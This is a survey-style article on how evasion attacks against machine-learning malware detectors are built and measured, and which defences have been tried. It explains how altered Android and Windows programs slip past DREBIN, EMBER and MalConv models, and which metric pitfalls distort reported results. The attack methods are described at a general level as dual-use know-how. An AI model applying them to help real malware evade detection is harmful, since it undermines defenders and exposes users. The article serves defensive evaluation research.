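# Adversarial robustness of malware classifiers: how attacks are measured and which defences have been tried

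## Malware classifiers and evasion attacks

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a program as malicious or benign. An older method matches files against signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. Security companies turned to classifiers because signature matching could not keep up with the volume of new malware. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020. A model trained on many examples can flag a program that no analyst has seen before.

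In an evasion attack, a malware author alters a malicious program, without changing what it does, to try to make a classifier label it benign. The altered program is an adversarial example, the general machine learning term for an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. A classifier's robustness is its ability to keep catching malware under such attacks.

### Static and dynamic analysis

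Static analysis examines a program's file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually in an isolated test environment (a sandbox), and records which files it changes, which servers it contacts, and which system functions it calls.

Dynamic analysis is appealing because behaviour is what makes a program malicious, but it is difficult in practice. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) notes that running every file in an instrumented virtual machine takes a lot of computing, that some malware can detect the sandbox and change its behaviour there, and that the sandbox may not resemble the machines the malware was written for. On phones, the overhead of run-time monitoring is a further obstacle. Static analysis can miss code that a program hides or downloads later, and no static method can settle every case, even in theory, but a static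 check can stop a malicious file before it runs.

Most robustness research concerns static detectors, probably in large part because the work is easier to reproduce. Anyone with the file and the code can recompute static features, whereas dynamic studies, as Raff and colleagues note, often depend on emulation environments that outsiders cannot obtain. One exception is *Tarallo* (2025), which studies evasion of a detector that classifies the sequence of system functions a program calls.

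### Android: DREBIN and RAMDA

An Android app comes as a single package file, the APK, which contains the compiled code and a manifest declaring what the app needs from the phone. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced DREBIN, a detector that extracts eight sets of strings from the manifest and the code. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system messages the app listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions, permissions the app actually uses, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses.

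Every distinct string in the collection becomes one feature, with the value 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. The original collection produced about 545,000 features. Any single app has only a tiny fraction of them, so its vector is sparse, meaning that almost all its values are zero. Later detectors also use this representation. *DeepTrust* (2025) uses DREBIN features in a recent competition benchmark, where they number 1,461,078.

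The original classifier is a linear support vector machine. Training assigns each feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ, and an app is classified as malware if the weights of the features it contains add up to more than a threshold. Arp and colleagues valued this design because they could explain a verdict to the user by listing the app's features with the largest weights. It also makes evasion possible, since anyone who can change which features are present can change the score.

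Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduced RAMDA in *Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks*. It also uses yes/no features, but its feature space is dense and low-dimensional. The smaller space reduces accuracy somewhat. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model on both representations of the same apps and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A neural network scored 88.9% on DREBIN features and 82.8% on RAMDA features. A decision tree scored about two points lower on RAMDA features, and a linear support vector machine fell from 86.1% to 71.3%.

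### Windows: EMBER and MalConv

Windows programs use the portable executable (PE) format, which consists of headers that describe the file to the operating system, followed by sections holding code, data and resources such as icons. EMBER is both a dataset and a fixed method for converting a PE file into numbers. In the original version, which Anderson and Roth (2018) describe in *EMBER*, five groups of features require software to parse the file: general properties, header fields, imported functions, exported functions and section properties. Three other groups need no parsing. They record how often each byte value occurs in the file, how often it occurs at each level of local randomness, and statistics about the file's readable text.

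Lists of function names vary in length, so the recipe hashes them into a fixed number of bins. The result is a vector of 2,351 numbers. The third version of the recipe, in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), produces 2,568. The usual classifier for these vectors is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees added one after another during training, each correcting the errors of those before it.

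MalConv, a neural network designed by Raff and colleagues, classifies a file from its raw bytes, up to about two million of them, rather than from hand-made features. It first turns each byte into a short learned vector, because a byte's numerical value is a poor guide to its meaning. It then applies 128 learned filters to successive windows of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. This suits the PE format, whose contents can appear in almost any order. Final layers convert the responses into a probability that the file is malware.

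Anderson and Roth compared the two approaches on the same files. With fewer than 0.1% of benign files wrongly flagged, the boosted trees caught 92.99% of malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. On a laptop, computing the features for the trees took 20 hours and training took another three. MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors. Research on raw bytes has nevertheless continued, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces its move from convolutional networks like MalConv to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

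### Datasets

Researchers share malware freely, but copyright often prevents them from sharing benign software. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus products, also forbids its customers to redistribute files they download. The EMBER datasets therefore contain feature vectors, labels and hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file), but not the programs themselves. For the 2024 edition, Joyce and colleagues published code that lets anyone with VirusTotal access download the original files.

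| Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 129,013 Android apps, 2010–2012 | Extracted features for every app |
| EMBER, first edition | 1.1 million Windows files | Features, labels and hashes; no programs |
| SOREL-20M | 20 million Windows files | Labelled malicious and benign files; malware programs in disarmed form |
| MalDICT | 5.5 million files | Malware only, with tags for behaviour and other properties |
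| VirusShare | 41.7 million files | Malware programs; nothing benign |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows, Android and PDF | Features, labels and hashes; no programs |

Robustness researchers who have only feature vectors can alter the numbers but not the programs, so those who want working files have to collect them. For Android, they can use AndroZoo, a large repository of timestamped apps. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a collection that later studies reuse under the name DREBIN20.

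The labels also come from antivirus products, under rules that vary by dataset. In DREBIN, an app counts as malware if at least two of ten scanners flag it. The first edition of EMBER required more than 40 products to flag a malicious file and none to flag a benign one, which led Anderson and Roth to call their own dataset relatively easy. EMBER2024 requires only five unrelated products to flag a malicious file, and adds a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal initially missed. High detection rates on the older datasets are partly due to the absence of doubtful cases.

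### From score to verdict

A malware classifier gives each program a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The threshold is usually set by running the model on benign programs and choosing a value that wrongly flags a fixed share of them, known as the false-positive rate. This choice is called the operating point, and a detection rate means little unless it is reported as well.

Researchers commonly use a false-positive rate of 1%, which is already demanding. At that rate DREBIN caught 94% of malware, while the earlier static methods that Arp and colleagues tested caught between 10% and 50%. They justified the 1% rate by noting that the average American smartphone had 41 apps installed in 2012. But if errors are independent, about a third of such phones would show at least one false alarm. The ten antivirus products in the same comparison had false-positive rates between 0%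 and 0.3%.

False positives are a bigger problem when malware is rare. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 94% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate raises 94 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At a 0.1% rate, the false alarms drop to about 100. Joyce and colleagues therefore write that many detection tasks need rates below 0.1%, and *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) proposes 0.1% as the upper limit for benchmarks. The gradient-boosted classifier released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malware at the looser 1% rate.

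The detection threshold also affects how hard evasion is. A higher threshold flags fewer benign programs, but it leaves detected malware closer to the threshold, so a smaller drop in score is enough to evade detection. The first EMBER classifier needed a threshold of 0.871 to keep false positives under 0.1%. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), an early study of attacks on MalConv, used 0.5. Attack success rates from two such set-ups are not directly comparable.

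### A formal definition of evasion

Let *z* be a program and φ the feature map, the procedure that turns the program into a vector φ(*z*). The set of all programs is the problem space; the set of vectors is the feature space. A scoring function *h* assigns a number to the vector, and the classifier *f* compares that number with a threshold τ:

*f*(*z*) = malware if *h*(φ(*z*)) ≥ τ, and benign otherwise.

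For DREBIN, φ is the extraction of strings and *h* the sum of weights. In MalConv the network learns most of φ itself. Now take a malicious program *z* with *f*(*z*) = malware. An evasion attack succeeds if it yields a program *z*′ such that

1. *z*′ preserves the malicious behaviour of *z*, and
2. *f*(*z*′) = benign.

One run of the classifier shows whether a modified program *z*′ evades it. Checking that *z*′ still behaves like the original program *z* is much harder, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count *z* and *z*′ as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a suite. If the suite has too few tests, a program that no longer works could be counted as a successful evasion.

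Many studies use a shorter version that leaves out the program. They start from the vector *x* = φ(*z*) and look for a change δ, within a limit called the perturbation budget, such that *h*(*x* + δ) < τ. With yes/no features, the size of δ is the number of features that change. The resulting vector *x* + δ may not be realizable, meaning that no working, still malicious program produces it.

Evasion leaves the trained model as it is, whereas poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns.

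### What the attacker knows

Every robustness result depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its learned parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and receives at most the model's outputs, either a score or only a label. Grey-box attacks cover everything between the two, so the term is imprecise unless a study specifies what the attacker knows.

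Two recent papers differ widely in what they assume about the attacker. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the features and the training procedure but not the training data, the architecture or the parameters. In the main threat model of *DeepTrust*, the attacker knows the features and how scores become labels, and can use the model without limit. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that knowing the features is critical to attacks that are prepared on one model and then used against another.

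A white-box attack does not always show the worst case, because knowing the model does not guarantee a good search for ways to evade it. Bostani and colleagues count treating a white-box result as the worst case among the common mistakes in evaluation. One of their hardened neural networks still detected 59.3% of malware after an attack with perfect knowledge, but only 48.4% after EvadeDroid, a black-box attack with the same perturbation budget.

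### History

Researchers have trained static detectors for Windows programs since at least 2001. Concern about adversarial examples came later, from image recognition, where work published in 2014 showed that small, deliberate changes could mislead neural networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) extended this research to Android malware, using the DREBIN data, and *Adversarial Malware Binaries* extended it to MalConv two years later. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which only about 40 dealt with malware, many of them only in the feature space. The release of EMBER gave researchers a common reference point, and its first paper had more than 600 citations by 2025. The 2018 edition is now old, but *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026)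 still uses a classifier trained on it. Defences have meanwhile moved closer to real files, and *REPLICANT* (2026) describes systems for both Android and Windows that repeatedly attack a detector with altered programs and retrain it on the results.

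## Changing a program versus changing its features

An attacker targeting an image classifier can alter the pixel values directly, since they are the model's input and any set of values between 0 and 255 can be saved as a picture. With a malware detector, an attacker who has found a feature vector *x* + δ that the detector labels benign still has to find a program that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

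The feature map φ has no inverse because it is neither one-to-one nor onto. It is not one-to-one because it discards information, so two apps with quite different code get the same DREBIN vector if they contain the same strings. It is not onto because some vectors belong to no program. For example, if a detector records the share of a file made up by each of the 256 byte values, the shares must add up to one. Raising one share and leaving the other 255 unchanged therefore produces a vector that no file can have.

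The feature mapping φ is also not differentiable. Attacks on image models follow the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but an app either requests a permission or does not. A white-box attacker can still compute a gradient for the features and learn which would lower the score, but that gradient does not show how to edit the program.

This problem affects even MalConv, which reads the file's own bytes. MalConv replaces each byte with a learned vector, and an attack may arrive at an altered vector that matches none of the 256 possible bytes. Even a valid byte may damage the program, since, as Park and Yener point out, changing a single byte of its code can produce a bad instruction.

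The 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* distinguishes an "adversarial PE feature" from "adversarial PE malware". It adds that an attacker may find a program that matches the intended feature vector, submit it, and still see the detector flag it.

### Four constraints on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues replace the search for δ with a search for *T*, a sequence of transformations that turns the program *z* into *T*(*z*). They require four things of the result:

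- The attacker has the means to carry out every transformation in *T* automatically. Some attackers can only add to a program, while others can also remove or rewrite parts of it.
- *T*(*z*) preserves the behaviour of *z*, as judged by a suite of tests.
- *T*(*z*) is plausible, meaning that a person who examines it would take it for an ordinary program.
- *T*(*z*) survives preprocessing. For every clean-up step *A* that a defender might run before classification, such as deleting code that never executes, *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*).

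These requirements determine which feature changes are possible, but a feature vector cannot represent all of them. For example, an attacker may want the altered app to be about as large as benign ones, but a detector that does not record size has no feature for this requirement.

ATMPA, a 2019 attack on detectors that treat Windows files as greyscale images, altered the image much as one would a photograph, ignoring the program's behaviour. Unlike the impossible byte shares above, the altered image does correspond to a string of bytes, but the changes destroyed the file's structure and the program no longer ran properly.

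The requirement that an attack survive preprocessing is less clear-cut. An early Android attack by Grosse and colleagues only added entries to the manifest, at most 20 of them, which left the app's behaviour intact. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could detect and remove permissions the code never uses. The attack may fail against a detector that does this but works against one that doesn't, so whether it counts as realistic depends on the defender. The formal condition, that preprocessing must leave the modified program unchanged, also seems stricter than necessary. An attacker only needs the program to be labelled benign after preprocessing, and a clean-up step would also change many ordinary programs, because they contain code that never runs.

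Plausibility is hard to test automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues mostly argue that their altered apps are plausible because the added code is copied from real apps and so looks real. They also compared the altered apps with benign ones on size and similar statistics, and found that most fell within the normal range.

### Side effects

A real change usually alters more features than the attacker had in mind. Added code may need other code or resources to support it, and some of these register as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a separate vector η:

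φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

The side effects come from keeping the program valid, not from following the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0 gives a malicious app a score of 0.4. A planned change δ that lowers the score by 0.5 would bring it to −0.1, which is benign. If the side effects add 0.3, the finished app scores 0.2 and the detector still catches it. Side effects are hard to predict because the same addition can have different ones in different programs.

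### The PK-Greedy attack

Pierazzi and colleagues applied the framework in an attack on DREBIN that later papers call PK-Greedy. The attacker has perfect knowledge of the model and picks changes greedily, by how much each one lowers the score. The attack only adds code, taken from benign apps, and the added code never runs. Its targets were DREBIN's original classifier and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Every app the attack managed to produce evaded detection. Most took less than 100 seconds to modify.

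That 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the software failed. Between 73.3% and 89.5% of attempts produced an app, depending on the target and on how far below the threshold the attack aimed. If failures count as misses, those figures are the success rates. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude the failures because they attribute them to bugs in a research tool. This is fair for judging whether evasive programs exist, but less fair for judging how easily an attacker can get one.

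Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) later reran Pierazzi and colleagues' original code in *DroidBreaker*, a study that also introduces an attack of that name. The original code produced only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the four ran. Part of the difference from the earlier results may come from the test, since Pierazzi and colleagues started their apps on an emulator and Scano and colleagues used a phone with Android 11. After one repair, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran. After a second repair, all 50 ran.

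Side effects were also large in the rerun. The attack had allowed for an average of 5.0 side-effect features on DREBIN and 13.3 on Sec-SVM, but it changed 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively. The apps grew by 23.87% on average.

### Checking that the program still works

Many studies do not check whether the altered program still works. Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) reviewed a decade of attacks that alter real Android apps in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*. For 20 of the 32 attacks in their table, the original researchers did not test whether the app still worked, and for another three they only installed and started it. Berger and colleagues blame a common belief that the changes are harmless. The Windows survey similarly reports that most studies assert, after only limited inspection, that their changes preserve behaviour.

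An altered file can follow the PE format and still crash, or run without crashing but no longer do anything malicious, so the survey treats valid format, execution and malicious behaviour as separate properties. Similarly, the fact that an altered Android app starts is weak evidence that it is still malicious, because malicious code often works in the background without changing what is on the screen or writing to the log.

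Scano and colleagues found that none of ten earlier Android attacks included a test that could reliably detect a change in behaviour. Their own test runs the original and altered apps through the same kind of automated session on a phone, for four minutes each, and records calls to security-relevant system functions. The altered app fails if it crashes or omits a call that the original made. They applied the test to PK-Greedy, their own DroidBreaker, and two other published attacks, ADE and AdvDroidZero. For Windows, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples* (2023) reports comparable figures for gym-malware, a published attack tool.

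| Attack | Altered programs that ran | Altered programs that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy, original code | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| PK-Greedy, after both repairs | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| gym-malware (Windows) | 94% | 62% |

Some of these numbers call for caution. Scano and colleagues give 32 for the repaired PK-Greedy in their table and 38 in their text. The ADE apps came from ADE's developers, because ADE could not rebuild any app in the new dataset. The people who designed the test also designed the attack with the best result. Still, in every row where most programs ran, some of them no longer behaved as before, and a study that checks only whether a program starts would count those as successes.

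Counting broken apps as failures can greatly reduce published success rates. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN with 84% of apps from one dataset, but Scano and colleagues estimate 48% after accounting for broken apps. They multiplied the evasion rate by the share of apps that still worked, which assumes that an app's chance of breaking is independent of its chance of evading.

Behavioural tests can also be wrong. Some malware does not work even before it is altered. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), an Android study, only 90% of the original malicious apps passed the functionality test. Without that baseline, the failure of the other 10% would be wrongly attributed to the attack. Programs can also behave differently from one run to the next. For *Tarallo*, the researchers ran the original and altered malware five times each in a sandbox and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. They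 suspect that some of the remaining differences are due to chance, which earlier studies with single runs could not have noticed. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a study of Windows malware, acknowledges that no such test can guarantee equivalence in every environment, because some malware calls different functions on different machines.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), earlier Windows attacks either changed only parts of the file that have no function, which may limit their effectiveness, or ran variants in a sandbox to discard broken ones.

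### What counts as a small change

Research on images has two good reasons to limit attacks to small changes. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) argue that neither applies to malware in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study of Gmail's malware scanning. The first reason is that an altered picture of a cat is an adversarial example only if a person still sees a cat. But a file that still does harm after 1,000 altered bytes is still malware, however it looks to a person. The second is that heavy noise in an image would give the attack away to anyone looking. In a file, there is no inherent reason why 100 altered bytes should be more obvious than 10.

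Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) agree, and in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* they propose a different limit. Let *M* be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write *P* ≤ₘ *P*′ if some sequence of them turns program *P* into *P*′. A detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≤ₘ *P*′,

*h*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *h*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ τ.

Under this definition, no sequence of available transformations can turn a detected program into an undetected one. The guarantee depends on limits to what the attacker can do. For example, ready-made tools can add material to a file, but some removals require the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. The definition's weak point is the list *M*, because the guarantee does not cover transformations the defender failed to anticipate.

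Feature counts can also make a defence look better than it is. Evading Sec-SVM takes more altered features than evading the original classifier, but one insertion can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues found little difference in size and other statistics between the apps that evaded the two classifiers. They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort in features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. The measured size of an attack also depends on the unit counted. The repaired PK-Greedy attack changed between 20 and 27 features on average, but 913.5 components of the app.

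Gimenez and colleagues go further and call the size of a change insignificant. That is probably too strong, because larger changes give a program more chances to break. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues typically failed after about ten modifications.

Nasr and colleagues still report the number of altered bytes because their attack always succeeds against an undefended model given enough changes, so a single success rate would be uninformative. The success rate at each number of bytes roughly measures difficulty and allows defences to be compared on a common scale. If changing a handful of bytes is enough, the model is clearly fragile, whether or not a real attacker would care about using so few. A distance limit is also mathematically convenient. Bostani and colleagues explain that adversarial training repeatedly searches for the worst altered version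 of a sample, usually within a set distance of the original.

### What a feature-space result can show

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Every program has a feature vector, so if *T*(*z*) evades the detector, changing *x* to the vector of *T*(*z*) evades it too. The converse holds if the attacker can produce any permitted feature change exactly, with a valid program and no side effects. Images nearly meet this condition, but software generally does not.

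A failed feature-space attack could therefore be strong evidence of robustness, but only if the search was exhaustive and the permitted changes included everything a real attacker can do. A typical test does not meet these conditions. For example, a test that allows at most 50 feature changes does not measure whether the classifier would detect a malicious program with 500 changed features.

A successful feature-space attack shows that the model misclassifies some feature vectors, but it does not show that any working malware could have those features. Bostani and colleagues call such an attack constrained if it respects known limits, such as features that cannot change, and unconstrained if it ignores them. Constraints make the result more credible only to the extent that they match the limits on real programs.

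*Phantomware* (2026) gives a formal argument that no attack algorithm can succeed on a malware sample if the detector flags every working variant of it. The argument shows that such samples are possible, not how common they are. When an attack on real programs fails, the cause may therefore be a strong detector or a poor search.

Researchers disagree about how well feature-space results predict real attacks. Berger and colleagues, drawing on their own earlier experiments, say that these results are not a good proxy for real attacks on Android. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate in advance the side effects that changing a program has on its features. Scano and colleagues calculated them for DREBIN, and their attack changed no more features than an idealised one that edits the feature vector directly. DREBIN may be an easy case, because each of its features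 is a string and it is fairly simple to tell which strings a change affects. The gap between feature-space and real attacks is likely to be wider for features that summarise a whole file, such as EMBER's byte statistics, because almost any edit shifts many of their values.

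## Attack success rate and detection under attack

Evasion studies report results under several names, and two studies can use the same name for different calculations. Most of the differences come from the denominator, the set of files over which a study takes its percentage.

### Three rates and what they divide by

Suppose a test set contains *N* malicious programs, and the detector flags *D* of them before any attack. The attacker alters those *D* programs, and *E* of them then escape. The programs that the detector missed from the start need no alteration and stay missed. Then:

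- attack success rate = *E* / *D*
- robust accuracy = (*D* − *E*) / *D*
- true-positive rate under attack = (*D* − *E*) / *N*

Robust accuracy is one minus the attack success rate, so the two carry the same information. The true-positive rate, which is the share of all malware that the detector catches, also depends on how much it caught to begin with:

true-positive rate under attack = (*D* / *N*) × (1 − attack success rate).

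The difference can reverse a ranking. Take two detectors tested on the same 1,000 malicious files:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Escaped after the attack | 450 | 240 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| True-positive rate under attack | 45% | 36% |

B has the lower attack success rate, but A catches 90 more malicious files under attack. The last row usually matters more to someone choosing a detector, because a missed file does the same harm whether or not its author had to alter it. The attack success rate measures only how much the attack adds to the detector's existing failures. Taken alone, it makes detectors that catch little look better than they are. A detector that flags only ten files and loses none of them has an attack success rate of 0%. The rate is also unstable for such a detector,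 since a single escape would raise it to 10%.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the attack success rate over detected malware only, and reports the F1 score and the share of missed malware separately. The competition that *DeepTrust* entered scores the true-positive rate instead. A detector must first flag no more than 1% of a set of benign apps, so that it can't win by flagging almost everything. The organisers then measure how much malware it detects when the attacker may alter 0, 25, 50 or 100 features, and the result at 100 decides the winner.

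Image research often uses another denominator. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, divides by the whole dataset and counts an image that the model already gets wrong as a success that needed no change. For the 1,000 malicious files above, this definition gives an attack success rate of 55% for A and 64% for B, so A does better than B here, though it did worse under the earlier definition of attack success rate.

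The numerator can vary too. *ALIBI* (2026) studies language models that act as malware analysts and give one of four verdicts: benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Its strict attack success rate counts only files whose verdict changes from malicious to benign, while its soft rate counts any downgrade from malicious. Suppose a model calls 100 files malicious, and after the attack it calls 20 of them benign, 10 unknown, 30 suspicious and 40 malicious. The strict rate is 20% and the soft rate is 60%. Which rate matters depends on what happens to a suspicious file. The attack has failed if the security software blocks the file, but it may well have worked if the file merely joins a long queue for human review.

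When *ALIBI* compares several models on Windows files, it takes the pre-attack verdicts from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gives every model the same denominator, but a model's count of escapes can include files it would have missed without any attack.

### Attacking the same malware

Comparing two detectors at the same false-positive rate and under the same attack can still be unfair, because each one is attacked on a different set of files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) encountered this problem in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* when they compared nine versions of a Windows detector, one undefended and eight hardened in different ways. Each version needs its own threshold to reach a given false-positive rate, so each catches different malware. A version that catches many borderline files can lose more detections under attack.

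To fix this, they attack only the common malware set, which contains the malicious files that all nine models flag at the chosen false-positive rate. They calculate each model's attack success rate over those files alone.

The effect on detectors A and B could be large. Suppose that A's 900 detections include all 600 of B's, and that 180 of A's 450 escapes come from those shared files. On the shared files, A's attack success rate is then 30% and B's is still 40%. A's other 270 escapes come from the 300 files that only A caught before the attack. A would have the worse figure in the table only because it caught more malware.

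The drawback of this remedy is that the common set is small, which makes the measured rates imprecise. Li and colleagues tested on five months of malware at three false-positive rates, which gave 15 common sets of between 54 and 541 files. The smallest came from the 1,337 malicious files collected in September 2024, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If 5 of 54 files escape detection, the rate is 9.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 20%. If 50 of 541 escape, the interval is about 7% to 12%.

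The shared files are also the easiest to detect. One of the hardened models detected only 31.3% of unaltered malware on average, compared with 70.3% for the undefended model, and every file it missed was excluded from the test for all nine models. The remaining malware is detected by even the weakest model, so it probably scores well above the other models' thresholds. The measured rates therefore probably understate how often an attacker would succeed against everything a good model detects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains only the most confidently detected malware.

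The rates also depend on which models are compared, since adding a tenth would change the common set and therefore the scores of the other nine. A common set is a good way to rank models within one study, but its rates should not be carried over to another. These rates also don't show how much malware each model catches without an attack, so Li and colleagues report that figure separately, over all the malware in the test. The true-positive rate under attack avoids the problem more simply, since every detector has the same *N*, but it cannot separate the harm done by the attack from detection that was already weak.

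### Measuring what a defence adds

A hardened model may be robust because of its defence, or because the model was already hard to evade. Bostani and colleagues wanted to compare the effect of one defence, adversarial training, on models that start from very different levels. They measure robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen malicious apps that the detector had caught, once for the undefended model (*R*ᵥ) and once for the hardened one (*R*ₕ), both in per cent. The relative robustness is

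(*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ) / (100 − *R*ᵥ) × 100.

The formula divides the defence's gain in detection by the largest gain possible, so in effect it measures the share of former escapes that the defence now stops. A rise in detection from 20% to 60% scores 40/80, or 50%, because escapes fall from 80 to 40 per hundred attacked files. A rise from 60% to 80% also scores 50% (20/40), because escapes fall from 40 to 20.

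Relative robustness is sensible for judging a training method but poor for choosing a detector, since one of the two models in the example lets through twice as many attacked files as the other. When the undefended model is already strong, small changes also swing the score widely. Starting from 95%, a rise to 97% scores 40% and a fall to 93% scores −40%, although each is a difference of only 20 files in 1,000. At 100%, the formula divides by zero. Papers that report relative robustness should also give *R*ᵥ and *R*ₕ.

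The result also depends on the attack budget. Bostani and colleagues test each hardened model with the same budget it was trained to withstand, which makes defences easier to compare but assumes the attacker stays within that budget. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attack success rate against one hardened model was 3.2% within its training budget and 75.9% at four times that budget.

### Success at different budgets

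A single attack success rate describes one perturbation budget. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) writes the rate as ASRₖ, the share of attacks that evade detection with at most *k* altered features. Calculating ASRₖ for many values of *k* gives a curve of success rate against budget.

The true attack success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, because an attacker who may alter 50 features can also alter only 25. If the measured rate falls, the search for evasive changes worked less well at the larger budget, and the fall is not evidence of a more robust detector.

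Curves of attack success against budget matter most when those of two detectors cross, because which detector is better then depends on the budget. Suppose 10% of attacks evade detector C at a budget of 25 features and 70% at a budget of 100, while 30% and 50% evade detector D at the same budgets. C would look more robust in a paper that tested only at 25 features, and D would in one that tested only at 100.

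Some attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of searching within a fixed budget. Studies of these attacks often report the median size of the change, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. This median and the success rate at a fixed budget are each one point on a curve of success rate against budget, so one cannot be calculated from the other alone.

Some researchers rank detectors by the area under the curve. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same files and attacked them with several methods, using 5,000 programs. They measured the size of a change as the number of bytes the attack inserted, deleted or replaced. For each size, they calculated the share of altered programs that a detector still flagged, and they scaled the area under this curve to run from 0 to 1. The boosted trees trained on EMBER features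 scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18, although both had an F1 score of 0.99 on unaltered files.

The area also has drawbacks. Some of the attacks in *EXE-Bench* add megabytes to a file, and the largest change in the benchmark sets the length of the axis. If that were five million bytes, the first 5,000 would make up a thousandth of the area. A detector that fails after 50 altered bytes would then get nearly the same score as one that fails only after 5,000, even though Ponte and colleagues themselves consider that difference important. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that the area depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, so it does not fairly compare models that start at different levels. Publishing the curve along with the area solves both problems.

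Image researchers also use the far end of the curve, where there is no limit on the change, to check the attack itself. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed, so an attack that sometimes fails there has probably been set up wrongly. This check is less useful for malware, because an attacker who can only add material to a program may be unable to evade some detectors however much they add. A success rate that levels off below 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attack is faulty.

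### Weak attacks and worst-case scoring

An attack success rate measures how well one attack worked, so a weak attack makes any model look robust. A better attack by someone with the same knowledge and means could succeed more often. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the detector's vulnerability to such attackers, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on its robustness.

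Li and colleagues tested attacks on an undefended detector that converts each file into an image and classifies the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that adjusts the input numbers along the gradient, evaded the detector for 100% of the samples in the common malware set. MalGuise, a black-box attack that modifies the program itself, evaded it for only about 13%.

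Both results leave the detector's robustness uncertain. The 100% may overstate the danger, because PGD changes the pixels directly and the resulting images may not be realizable as working programs. The 13% for MalGuise may be too low. Li and colleagues ran the same code against MalConv, and more than 90% of the files evaded it, so the attack is not weak in general. MalGuise edits only a few places in the file, and they suggest that this barely alters the image, so the detector's score does little to guide the search. If they are right, some of the apparent robustness comes from the difficulty of searching, and a different search might find evasive programs that this one missed. They did not run MalGuise for much longer because it was already slow, and they argue that a real attacker would face the same obstacle.

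Researchers usually guard against relying on a weak attack by running several and scoring the worst case, so that a file counts as caught only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of files, the worst-case success rate is 30% when they succeed on the same files and 60% when they succeed on entirely different ones. Reporting the two rates separately, or averaging them, would not show which is true.

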